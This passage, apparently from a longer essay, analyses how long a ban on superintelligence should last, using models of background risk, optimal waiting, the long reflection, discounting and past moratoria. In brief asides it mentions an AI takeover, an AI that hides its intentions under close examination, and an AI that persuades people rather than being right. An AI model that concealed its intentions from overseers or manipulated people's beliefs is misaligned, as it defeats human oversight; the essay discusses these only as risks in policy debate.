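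Progress may push the curve of yearly risk up at first, if new weapons come before new defences. But a society that moves faster along the same path spends less time at each dangerous level, so the area under the curve shrinks. If technology stops for good, the curve becomes a flat line above zero. The area beneath it grows without limit, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through nuclear standoffs and industrial pollution again, and if such setbacks were repeated enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

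This argument is much weaker against a 50-year halt than against a permanent one. If the yearly risk is 0.01%, a 50-year halt adds 0.005 to the area under the curve, and the chance of survival falls by the same 0.5% as before. In an earlier draft from 2020, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects. For that to be true of a 50-year ban, the yearly risk would have to be far higher than 0.01%, or the ban would have to do further damage that outlasted it.

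Lost wealth might do such damage. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to spend more on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model, the risk can therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. Carl Shulman, quoted in a 2020 online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that this earlier version treated safety policy as if the whole world decided together how much danger to accept. His objection matters for AI because MIRI wants a treaty on the grounds that rival countries cannot make that decision separately. An online *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad gives another objection, that the 2020 model assumed risk comes from consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. Trammell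 and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also concerns technology as a whole, whereas the treaties would stop only one part of it. Medicine, clean energy and most other research could continue, as could AI designed for particular uses such as diagnosing disease. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all technology.

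They even give an example in which faster progress is disastrous. Suppose that safety measures improve with time, whatever happens to technology, so that the yearly risk is

**A/(1 + t)²**

where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. If A grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive. If A grows in proportion to (1 + t)², the yearly risk never falls and catastrophe is certain. MIRI's case for a ban rests on an assumption of this kind, that people can make superintelligence safer while the technology itself stands still.

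Transition risk depends on the same assumption. If a dangerous experiment is just as dangerous in 2080 as in 2030, postponing it achieves nothing, and only giving it up would help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the latest version of their paper that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high, because risky technologies already exist and people remain exposed to them if growth stops. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the best speed can have a limit if running experiments faster makes them disproportionately more dangerous. Neither result rules out a ban that ends once the experiment is safer.

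### A year without science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) models a wider but much shorter halt, in which all of science pauses for a year. People lose a year of progress in health and income, but they postpone what he calls the time of perils, when new biological techniques let terrorists or governments design viruses worse than any in nature.

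The pause is a mistake if we consider only dangers that would not end civilisation. Science is worth continuing as long as the new dangers raise yearly mortality by less than about 0.15%, and Clancy expects a much smaller increase. His forecasts come from a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, debated the risks. The superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 4%, and the experts put it at about 10%.

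The risk of extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. If the experts are right, in one version of his model faster science is undesirable for anyone who thinks the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. On the impersonal view, the future is worth vastly more than that. If the superforecasters are right, as Clancy is inclined to think, only someone who places an extremely high value on the future should object to faster science.

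Clancy's results don't directly apply to an AI ban, because the two halts would affect different technologies. Clancy is cautious about biology partly because AI companies, working separately from academic science, might soon develop defences against engineered viruses. In that case, slowing biology would delay the weapons without delaying the defences. An AI ban could instead postpone the most powerful defences while biology continued to advance. This is probably the best reason to fear that the background risk during a ban would be well above 0.01%.

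### The best wait for the whole future

Binder's model, which section one mentioned briefly, brings these risks together in a single calculation. Let p be the chance that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe if people built it today, and let k be the rate at which research reduces that chance. After a wait of t years, the expected share of the future that remains, now including the delay loss, is

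**V(t) = exp(−(h + d)t) × (1 − p·exp(−kt))**

The first part is the retained share for a freeze of t years. The second part is the chance that the launch goes well, and it rises as safety research continues. Setting the slope of V to zero shows that V is greatest when the remaining AI risk is

**p·exp(−kt) = (h + d)/(k + h + d)**

and solving for t gives the best wait:

**t\* = (1/k) × ln[p(k + h + d)/(h + d)]**

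Suppose the AI risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, so that k is 0.105. With a background risk of 0.01%, the best wait before launch is about 60 years. By then the AI risk has fallen to roughly 1 in 1,000, about the level at which McAleese suggested people could regard the alignment problem as solved. With no background risk, only the loss of receding galaxies would limit the wait, to about 184 years.

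| Background risk per year | Best wait, safety progress of 10% a year | AI risk at launch, same progress | Best wait, safety progress of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 years | about 1 in 500 million | 1,695 years |
| 0.01% | 60 years | 0.1% | 391 years |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% | 170 years |
| 1% | 17 years | 8.7% | 3 months |

With safety progress of 10% a year, a tenfold error in the background risk, h, changes the best waiting time by only about 20 years, because h appears inside a logarithm. The figures in the last column are much more sensitive. Waiting gains hardly anything when research is slow and the world is already very dangerous.

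For people now alive, Bostrom's basic model gave a best wait of about 9 years from the same starting point, with a launch at 18.6% risk. The two calculations have nearly the same form and differ mainly in how much is lost with each year of waiting. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch and loses the chance of a very long life. On the impersonal view, those deaths hardly affect the total, and the yearly loss is the 1 in 10,000 chance that humanity loses its future. The first loss is 250 times the second. The best waits differ even more when research is slow. With progress of 1% a year, the best choice for existing people was to launch immediately at 50% risk, while on the impersonal view it is to wait almost four centuries.

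Each group would lose a great deal under the other's plan. A launch after 9 years would keep about 81% of the future's expected value, compared with 99% after 60 years. But a 60-year wait would cut the expected remaining life of people now alive from about 910 years to 350, and in Bostrom's basic model fewer than a quarter of them would live to see the launch. A 20-year wait would be a reasonable compromise, because it would keep about 94% of the future's value and still leave people now alive with an expected remaining life of about 810 years.

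In the impersonal calculation, ending a ban too early also loses far more than ending it too late. Lifting the ban after 20 years instead of 60 loses more than 5% of the future, while lifting it after 100 years loses only about 0.3%. Any length between 40 and 110 years comes within half a percentage point of the best result. This supports MIRI's decision to make its treaties hard to weaken, provided that somebody eventually lifts them.

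All of these waits assume that research keeps cutting the risk at the same rate for decades. But the ban would deny researchers the more powerful systems they most need to study, and Bostrom expects progress to be slower without them. If research cut the risk by 10% a year for 20 years and then stopped reducing it, there would be no reason to wait longer, and people would have to choose between launching at a 6% risk and never launching. The Statement's demand for scientific consensus could keep the ban in force at that point, since many scientists would not call a 6% risk safe.

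A government might also want to stop waiting long before it was best for humanity. Suppose it believed a rival had a 1% chance of destroying it each year, and it cared about its own survival as much as the formula assumes people care about the whole future. With safety progress of 10% a year, it would do best to launch after about 17 years, when the AI risk was still nearly 9%. Such a government could sign a 60-year ban in good faith and still have a strong reason to break it in the second decade, even if its estimate of the AI risk had not changed.

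## A halt lasting centuries or longer

Safety research could justify banning superintelligence for decades, or for a few centuries if progress were slow. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, have considered far longer waits. Even if humanity could settle the galaxies safely, it would still have to decide what to do with them, and it might be unable to reverse a bad decision. Ord and MacAskill therefore suggest a long reflection, a period in which people would resolve the major moral questions before taking any irreversible step.

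### Where the million years came from

In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill said that even dedicated moral thinkers have made terrible mistakes, such as Aristotle's defence of slavery, and that people today are probably making others just as bad. He imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what has value, once the risk of extinction was close to zero. He thought this would be a trivial delay if humanity might last for billions of years. He also hoped that people who disagree about the best future could at least agree to aim for this period of debate.

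MacAskill gave the longer figure in another 2018 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, where he said that the reflection might last "a million years or something". When the interviewer asked whether astronomical waste should limit the wait, he replied that even a million years was very little time. Earth has at least half a billion years left, and some stars will burn for 100 trillion years.

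MacAskill's million-year halt would apply to settling space and to committing civilisation to one direction, so it is much narrower than a freeze on advanced technology. People would already have advanced AI, which would do moral philosophy and present them with arguments, but they would keep the final decision or hand it over very gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He also thought it very unlikely that billions of people in rival countries would coordinate well enough to carry out the halt. Matthew Barnett, a critic of long AI pauses, later cited the million years as a suggested length for a pause in AI development, which is not what MacAskill described.

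Ord's version also begins after the danger has passed. In *The Precipice*, he writes that humanity could then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". According to a 2026 essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, he has since said that he did not intend this version as an exact proposal.

MacAskill mentioned the quicker alternative of dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. He expected this to turn out fairly well. But if some moral view is correct, many of the owners might never discover it, and he believes the best possible future is far better than a very good one.

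### How much thinking is enough?

A reflection might not take thousands of years if AI did most of the work. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI could eventually make more progress in a few years than people could in 1,000.

In an online exchange with MacAskill and others, the computer engineer Wei Dai favoured pausing AI for decades or more while people worked on the deepest questions in ethics and tried to enhance human intelligence. He worries that nobody knows how to check progress in philosophy except by human judgement, and that it may be easier for an AI to persuade people than to be right. Even an AI that tried to do what its users wanted could unintentionally corrupt their values.

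Dai also argued that a short pause may achieve little, because humanity has to solve several problems and failing at one could ruin the result. He illustrated this with a formula. Suppose that after a pause of x years the chance of having solved a particular problem is

**f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)**

The chance of solving one problem, f(x), starts at 50% and rises to 75% after 10 years and 88% after 20. If there are four such problems, the chance of solving them all is f(x)⁴, which starts at 6% and rises to 32% and then 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Dai also argued that gains might come late because each new generation of more intelligent people could speed up the work, and because humanity might at some point understand enough to make a good decision about AI itself.

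His formula supports a pause of decades better than one of centuries. After 50 years the chance of solving all four problems is 94%, so another 50 could add at most six percentage points. The problems may be much harder than the formula assumes. Another participant gave the opposing view that ordinary political leaders would run any real human reflection, and that AI systems may already reason about ethics better than those leaders do. Dai answered that an AI might give different answers to different people, and wondered what Elon Musk's own chatbot would tell him about philosophy.

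### Surviving the wait

If humanity waited a million years, it would lose only about 0.02% of the future because of galaxies receding out of reach. Surviving that long is a much harder problem. At the illustrative background risk of 0.01% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Ord and MacAskill avoid this result only by assuming that people have already made the world very safe.

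Natural dangers would remain even if people removed all the ones they had created. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a million-year reflection.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so that limit is less certain. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* gives a limit ten times lower at the same level of confidence.

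The table shows what each limit would mean for a long halt if natural extinction were the only danger.

| Yearly natural risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 93% | 49% | practically zero |
| 1 in 87,000 | 98.9% | 89% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 32% |

These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. If nothing smaller than a mass extinction could kill off humanity, its chance of surviving a million years would be at least 97%. People live all over the world and eat almost anything, which probably makes them harder to wipe out than most mammals.

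Humanity's long survival is good evidence that the risk of extinction is low, even though only survivors can examine such a record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias matters, using several models of how long people might take to develop science. If the risk were very high, the few species that developed science would usually have done so early, and they would look back on a short history. In the simplest model, the bias changes the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. It becomes serious only if early science was almost impossible, which the researchers consider implausible.

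The record gives no such reassurance about dangers that people have created. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times the highest limit in the table. A halt that left nuclear arsenals in place could not safely last for 10,000 years.

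To have a 99% chance of surviving a million-year wait, humanity would have to keep the total risk below about 1 in 100 million a year, and even two million years of survival cannot show that the risk is that low. People might also need to deflect large asteroids or feed themselves through a volcanic winter. MacAskill's proposal is compatible with those abilities, but a broader freeze on technology might rule them out.

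### The best length for a reflection

The formula for the best wait before launching superintelligence can also give a rough estimate of the best wait before settling space. Let p now be the share of the future's value that moral mistakes would waste if people settled space today. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that p could be very large. A civilisation that maximised pleasure, for example, might create almost nothing of value if what really mattered was getting what one wants. Suppose p is 90% and reflection halves the remaining loss every 1,000 years.

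With a natural risk of one in a million a year and no other danger, the best wait is about 9,300 years, close to MacAskill's first figure. At a background risk of 0.01% a year, it falls to about 2,800 years. If receding galaxies were the only limit, the best wait would be 22,000 years. Even with no risk, a million-year wait would be best only if reflection were so slow that halving the loss took about 64,000 years. If AI could halve the loss every year, 13 years would be enough at the 0.01% risk. These figures are guesses, but they show that vast resources justify a million-year wait only if reflection is also extremely slow.

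A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that people who reason for too long without testing their ideas tend to compound their errors, and suggested that humanity reflect while it expands. Experience would certainly help, and people could try out different societies on Earth during the halt. But settlers might entrench bad values in galaxies that nobody could later reach. Another objection is that the reflection might never end, which would turn a delay into a permanent loss.

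### Whether the end also moves

On Ord's curve of value over time, a perfectly safe delay is costly only if humanity's end date is fixed. Let v₀ be today's yearly value and v₁ the yearly value at the end. With a fixed end, a halt of T years changes the total by about

**−(v₁ − v₀) × T**

If the end comes T years later as well, the change is

**+v₀ × T**

The death of the sun would be a fixed end, as would an asteroid impact that people could not prevent. Ord's example of a moving end, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), is an invention so destructive that extinction always follows soon after its discovery. Bringing all progress forward by a year would then bring extinction forward too. He compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. The same reasoning applies to a permanent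 totalitarian regime and to an AI takeover. If the takeover always came ten years after the first superintelligence, postponing superintelligence would give people more years in control.

Suppose that a year now is worth 1 unit and a year at the end is worth 10. A 1,000-year halt then loses 9,000 units if the end comes on a fixed date, and gains 1,000 if the halt postpones the end by 1,000 years. The expected loss and gain are equal when the chance of a fixed end is 10%, as Ord points out for the reverse case of faster progress. If the final years were a billion times as good as today's, any chance of a fixed end above one in a billion would make delay bad on average. Anyone who expects an astronomically valuable future should therefore assume that delay loses some value.

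The loss is still small compared with the value of the whole future. If humanity spends a billion years at 10 units a year, the future is worth about 10 billion units, and the 9,000 units lost are less than one part in a million. A longer future would not increase this loss, because the halt would still replace only 1,000 years.

Danger during the halt matters far more than the delay itself. With a natural risk of one in a million a year, 1,000 extra years carry a 0.1% chance of losing all 10 billion units, for an expected loss of 10 million. The delay itself loses only 9,000 units if the end is fixed, and gains 1,000 if the end moves. Ord's simple formulas don't include the risk during the halt, although he suggests modelling it separately. If the end moves, delay adds value only if the extra years are almost perfectly safe or if waiting makes the later years safer.

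### Waiting for a colder universe

Some physicists and philosophers have suggested that waiting could increase what a civilisation achieves. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that nobody has seen any aliens because the oldest civilisations may have gathered their resources and gone quiet until the universe is colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

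The argument depends on the cost of erasing information. Erasing one bit requires an energy of at least

**E = kT × ln 2**

where k is a physical constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid many erasures by running its calculations reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about three degrees above absolute zero. In 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled almost to its final temperature, and each unit of energy could then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. Used at that point, the mass of Earth alone could power more computation than the whole observable universe could power today. The final temperature also settles when the waiting should stop. If space kept cooling forever, it would always pay to wait a little longer and nobody would ever use anything.

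Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in this argument. It assumes that a computer must release its entropy, or disorder, into the background radiation. But the universe is full of matter that could absorb the entropy instead. If one body is hotter than another, an engine can run on the difference, erase the computer's errors and move the entropy into the cooler body. The number of bits that a civilisation can erase in this way is

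**(S_max − S)/ln 2**

where S is the present entropy of the matter and S_max is the most it could hold. The temperature of space does not appear in this formula, so waiting gains nothing.

Waiting becomes useful only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. Until then, it could even put entropy into some of the cold background radiation by enclosing it in a container. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model simplifies an expanding universe, and that a more realistic one might undermine both arguments. Still, their main objection seems right, because the universe today is very far from a uniform temperature.

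Even if the original argument were correct, it would not support a halt to expansion. The civilisation that Sandberg and colleagues describe expands first and then goes dormant. A galaxy that has moved out of reach is useless however cold the universe becomes. On the other side of the debate, Bennett and colleagues conclude that cooling gives a civilisation an additional reason to control as much matter as possible.

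### Discounting the future

Many economists would reject these calculations because they give value in the distant future the same weight as value today. With a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay makes everything that follows worth 1% less, so a century's delay reduces the future's value by 63%, and a 10,000-year delay reduces it to almost nothing.

Discounting at 1% a year makes each year of delay 50 million times as costly as the loss of receding galaxies alone does. Without discounting, losing the future for good is 50 million times as bad as safely delaying it for a century. At a 1% discount rate, it is only 1.6 times as bad. If that rate is justified, most of the difference between a temporary halt and a permanent one disappears.

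Ord replies that the usual reasons for discounting do not apply to value itself. Economists have good reason to discount money, since people can invest it and an extra dollar does less for someone richer, but these calculations already measure how good people's lives are. Another reason is impatience, but Ord cites experiments suggesting that people are roughly indifferent about when a benefit arrives if it goes to someone else, such as a member of a future generation. Some economists also discount because an endless future would otherwise have infinite value. Ord avoids that problem by considering only futures that end.

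The consequences of a constant discount rate are also hard to accept. At 1% a year, preventing one death today would be worth more than preventing 20,000 deaths in 1,000 years' time. Someone in the eleventh century could have used the same reasoning to value a neighbour's life above the lives of 20,000 people today. A government may reasonably discount the cost of a dam, but that doesn't justify treating later people as less important.

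People who reject discounting can still object to a very long halt. Those who hold a person-affecting view, for example, can object that nearly everyone now alive would die within its first century.

### Would people's values survive?

Barnett instead doubts the assumption in Bostrom's arithmetic that a civilisation which expands after a million years will be as good as one that expands soon. He thinks people's values might change a great deal during the wait. He argues that if human values are so fragile that a small error in an AI could destroy them, thousands of years of cultural and biological change could destroy them too.

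If changing values made the eventual civilisation 1% worse every century, a 10,000-year halt would leave only 37% of the future's value, the same as a background risk of 0.01% a year. The halt itself might speed up the decline. Barnett fears that keeping AI illegal for a very long time would require a worldwide police state, and he points out that decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany.

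But values might also improve. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that if a civilisation had reached the stars a few centuries ago, it might have taken slavery with it, and one that left 60 years ago might have taken racial segregation. For those civilisations, a delay of a few hundred years would have been well worth it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people naturally approve of the values that won. In *Will MacAskill* (2022), an interview with Patel, MacAskill said that if the Nazis had won World War II, people today would probably be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. Patel then asked whether a long reflection would be dangerous. If moral change is random and modern values are unusually good, another 1,000 years would probably make them worse.

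MacAskill answered that moral progress "isn't a random walk", because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he admitted that this influence is weak. He also thinks that today's values are better than history would usually have produced, and that humanity could easily have missed out on democracy or the abolition of slavery. If so, values have more room to get worse, and the weak influence of good arguments may not prevent that. His case for the long reflection therefore depends on giving argument much more influence than it has had, through open debate and a willingness to keep options open, whereas a halt enforced by censorship would reduce that influence.

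Preventing a long halt would not preserve today's values either. MacAskill warns that if a small group suddenly gained control of a very powerful AI, the group's personal preferences could determine the entire future. Values could then go wrong within a few months, and people might never get another chance to correct them.

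## A human ban that is never lifted

If people could lift a ban but never do, the ban is revisable but still permanent. Its release rate is zero in practice, so on the impersonal view the retained share is also zero, as it is when an AI imposes the freeze.

Most bans would have some chance of ending. The table uses the second formula to show how much of the future survives at different release rates.

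| Average time until release | Retained share, background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year | Retained share, background risk of 1 in 100,000 a year | Retained share, no background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% | 99.9% | 99.999998% |
| 1,000 years | 91% | 99% | 99.99998% |
| 10,000 years | 50% | 91% | 99.9998% |
| 100,000 years | 9% | 50% | 99.998% |
| 1 million years | 1% | 9% | 99.98% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

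At the illustrative background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a ban with an average length of 10,000 years is as likely to end in catastrophe as to be lifted. A ban with an average length of a million years loses 99% of the future, which is almost as bad as a freeze that can never end. Receding galaxies account for very little of this loss, as the last column shows. A ban is therefore permanent in effect if it lasts until something else destroys humanity's prospects.

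### How a temporary ban becomes permanent

In 2023, Barnett described three ways a pause on AI could become indefinite. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law from the start, as many have done with human cloning. They could keep extending a pause they had intended to be short. Or regulators could leave AI legal but make the requirements so strict that nobody builds it, which is roughly what he thinks happened to nuclear power in the United States. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He mentioned a permanent ban as a further danger but did not consider it particularly plausible.

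An indefinite pause becomes permanent only if people keep choosing it. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to getting into cold water. A swimmer who has resolved to go in may decide at the edge to wait another minute, then do the same a minute later. He adds that a society could behave like this even if nobody in it was inconsistent. People in power are usually neither very old nor very sick, so it may suit them to wait a few decades. By then, their successors are about the age they were and have the same reason to wait.

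His timing model allows a rough test of this argument. If life after a successful launch is very long, a leader who cares only about surviving should launch when the remaining AI risk falls to

**m/(m + r)**

where m is the leader's own chance of dying this year and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. A healthy 45-year-old, with a 0.2% chance of dying this year, would want to wait. That chance rises with age, so the same person would want to launch about 15 years later. But if 45-year-olds always held power, the launch would come only when the risk had fallen to about 17%, which takes 110 years. The turnover of leaders makes the wait much longer but not endless, because the risk eventually falls low enough for even a young leader to accept. The swimmer's hesitation has no such limit. Bostrom expects competition to prevent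 endless delay in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A successful treaty might create exactly such a body.

A ban can also last because nobody can meet the conditions for lifting it. Barnett points out that many people mainly fear an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that developers could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries, if governments demanded it. Bostrom thinks that a rule permitting AI once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that governments would struggle to define the standard precisely enough.

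One participant in the debate over Barnett's essay replied that permanent restrictions were the aim. Governments would prohibit dangerous systems forever and permit any kind that experts found to be safe, much as they can ban nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work on better power stations. This is a good answer only if experts can recognise a safe system, because otherwise nothing would be permitted and the ban would never end. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that advocates of a pause rarely say "until when, and for what purpose", and argues that the deeper problem is that people are not safe enough to build or oversee powerful AI. A ban that lasted until they were would be even harder to lift, since it is hard to imagine a review conference agreeing that humanity had become safe.

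Lifting the ban may also become more frightening over time. The price of computing has fallen by half every two or three years since 1945. If that continued through a 50-year ban, the same money would buy about a million times as much computing by the end. AI could then advance abruptly once developers were free to use it. A government that foresaw this jump might extend the ban, which would make the eventual jump larger.

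A critic of Bostrom's paper answered that a proper ban would stop progress in hardware and algorithms too. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply to Barnett from the research group AI Impacts, also predicts that work on algorithms would slow dramatically as money and talent moved to other industries. Both points make a sudden jump less likely, which may remove one reason never to lift the ban. But Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is the kind most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. A ban strict enough to prevent the jump may therefore be harder to lift for that reason.

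If people become more reluctant to resume every year, the release rate falls over time and the second formula no longer applies. Suppose the rate starts at λ₀ and declines at a rate k. Leaving catastrophes aside, the chance that people never lift the ban is

**exp(−λ₀/k)**

If the ban had a constant 1% chance of being lifted each year, it would be certain to end eventually. If that chance started at 1% and shrank each year by 1% of its current value, there would be a 37% chance that the ban never ended. The two cases would look similar to people living in the first decade of the ban.

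### Would people find their way out?

The long reflection attracted similar objections. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argued that ordinary choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require far stronger coordination than preventing a few disasters. He warned that people would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block the decision, and it might continue forever.

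How long a ban lasts can depend heavily on the rule for ending it. Under MIRI's first treaty draft, any one member could keep the ban in force. Suppose 190 countries join and review the treaty every three years. If each country had a 99% chance of agreeing to lift the ban at each review, the ban would last about 20 years on average. If each had a 95% chance, it would last about 51,000 years on average, and at the illustrative background risk only 16% of the future would survive. This calculation exaggerates the danger because it treats each government's decision as independent, while real governments persuade and threaten each other, but a ban could still last a very long time even if nearly everyone wanted it to end.

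One reader replied to Hanson that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than a future in which uncontrolled competition destroyed what people value. Hanson would prefer an unrestricted society of emulated human brains to a reflection that never ended, so they disagree partly about values. The same reader pointed out that most of human history was extremely static, so people may be well suited to such a life. The reader meant this as a defence of the long reflection, but it also supports Hanson's fear that people would never leave it.

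Another reader suggested that the reflection could forbid only changes that are impossible to reverse and allow many that are very hard to reverse, which would require much less control. The reply was that, with enough effort, people could reverse almost anything except extinction, so the rule might forbid hardly anything.

In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Larks doubted that people would reason well during a long halt. Larks argued that false beliefs hurt people in war, in trade and in making a living. Without those pressures, ideas would spread because they were enjoyable to believe, made their followers look good or could be used to shame anyone who disagreed. Without economic growth, people could become richer only at each other's expense, and would use moral arguments to claim a larger share. Larks noted that Japan shut out most of the world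 for centuries and apparently made no great advance as a result.

MacAskill hoped that migration would show which societies were better. Larks replied that a society might attract people because it lived off its neighbours. MacAskill also suggested limiting the population of any country that might come to dominate the rest. Such a limit could stop people from moving to the places they preferred. Larks concluded that people should reflect while the economy grows and humanity settles space.

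Lukas Gloor, who has written about the same problem, largely agreed. He added that people who no longer faced poverty or disease might form different values from those who did, and that without competition their views might become more extreme. But he also thought people might find a long reflection so disorienting that they impulsively settled on some set of values to get it over with, ending the halt too soon. *Long reflection*, an online entry, makes the more basic criticism that reducing existential risk may itself require irreversible decisions about matters such as global government, so humanity may be unable to make itself safe first and choose its future afterwards.

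These objections are weaker against a ban on AI alone. Trade, elections and most science would continue, and Larks admits that even the long reflection does not clearly rule out economic growth. People could still become comfortable with the ban, and past bans offer some evidence about that risk.

### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Barnett divided past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. Several look different now.

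| Moratorium | Barnett's view in 2023 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Soon lifted | Ended in 1975, when scientists agreed on safety rules |
| US genetic screening, 2013 (partial) | Soon lifted | Regulators began authorising consumer tests in 2015 |
| US gain-of-function research, 2014 | Soon lifted | Ended in 2017, but a stricter policy began in 2026 |
| Above-ground nuclear tests, 1958 | Became indefinite | Collapsed in 1961; a 1963 treaty is still in force |
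| Human cloning | Became indefinite | Still illegal in many countries |
| Editing inherited human genes | Became indefinite | Still illegal in many countries |

Gain-of-function research gives viruses and other pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The US government has stopped funding gain-of-function research it considers dangerous, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy covers seven types of research, including the revival of extinct pathogens, and 40 projects halted in 2025 remain on hold, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation fear the vague wording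 will make the rules harder to follow. Barnett uses gain-of-function research as an example of a moratorium that soon ended, but it now looks more like his third route, in which people cannot tell how to get permission.

The history of nuclear testing is also more complicated than Barnett's list suggests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and exploded the most powerful bomb ever built, and the United States soon resumed too. The lasting ban came from a 1963 treaty, which France and China did not join. Both continued testing above ground, China until 1980.

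Barnett's best example of a short pause that became permanent is Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the suspension mostly revived an old policy.

American nuclear power shows that a halt can last without anyone planning it. No plant that began construction after 1978 opened until 2023. In 1973, officials expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts attributes this to regulations that gradually made new plants uneconomical, though a reader of Barnett's essay questioned how much regulators were to blame. Other industries kept growing, and the country did not become a police state. AI Impacts expects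 a long AI ban to be similar. It also notes that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970, so regulation in one leading country may have slowed research everywhere.

These cases are very weak evidence of how likely a global AI ban is to become permanent. Barnett's list has three moratoria that ended and three that lasted. Barnett chose well-known examples, but even with a random sample of six, the 95% confidence interval for the true share that last would run from about 12% to 88%. None of the moratoria covered a technology as profitable as AI might be, and a reactor is much harder to copy than software.

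The lasting bans are also too young to show whether they are permanent. The nuclear test treaty is 63 years old. If treaties like it had a 1% chance of ending each year, 53% would last that long. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, more than 99% would. The treaty's survival is therefore less than twice as likely at the lower rate. But an AI ban with a 1% chance of ending each year would keep 99% of the future, while one with a 1 in 10,000 chance would keep half.

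AI Impacts accepts that most of its evidence concerns halts of about 50 years, which are some evidence about a century but much weaker evidence about 1,000 years. It argues that an institution lasts only if each generation persuades the next to keep it, which is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last 10,000 years. For a ban to last that long, with a new generation every 30 years, each generation could have only about a 0.3% chance of lifting it. But past rebellions and changes of government may be a poor guide to the future. In the online discussion of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, one reader warned that if new technology removed the threat of uprisings, elites could ban much more than they can now.

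### The break-even chance of permanence

A ban may be worthwhile even if it could become permanent. Let p₀ be the chance of an AI catastrophe without the ban, p₁ the chance if people lift the ban and then build AI, and q the chance that they never lift it. If a permanent ban loses the whole future, the ban pays when

**(1 − q)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀**

which means that q must be below

**(p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁)**

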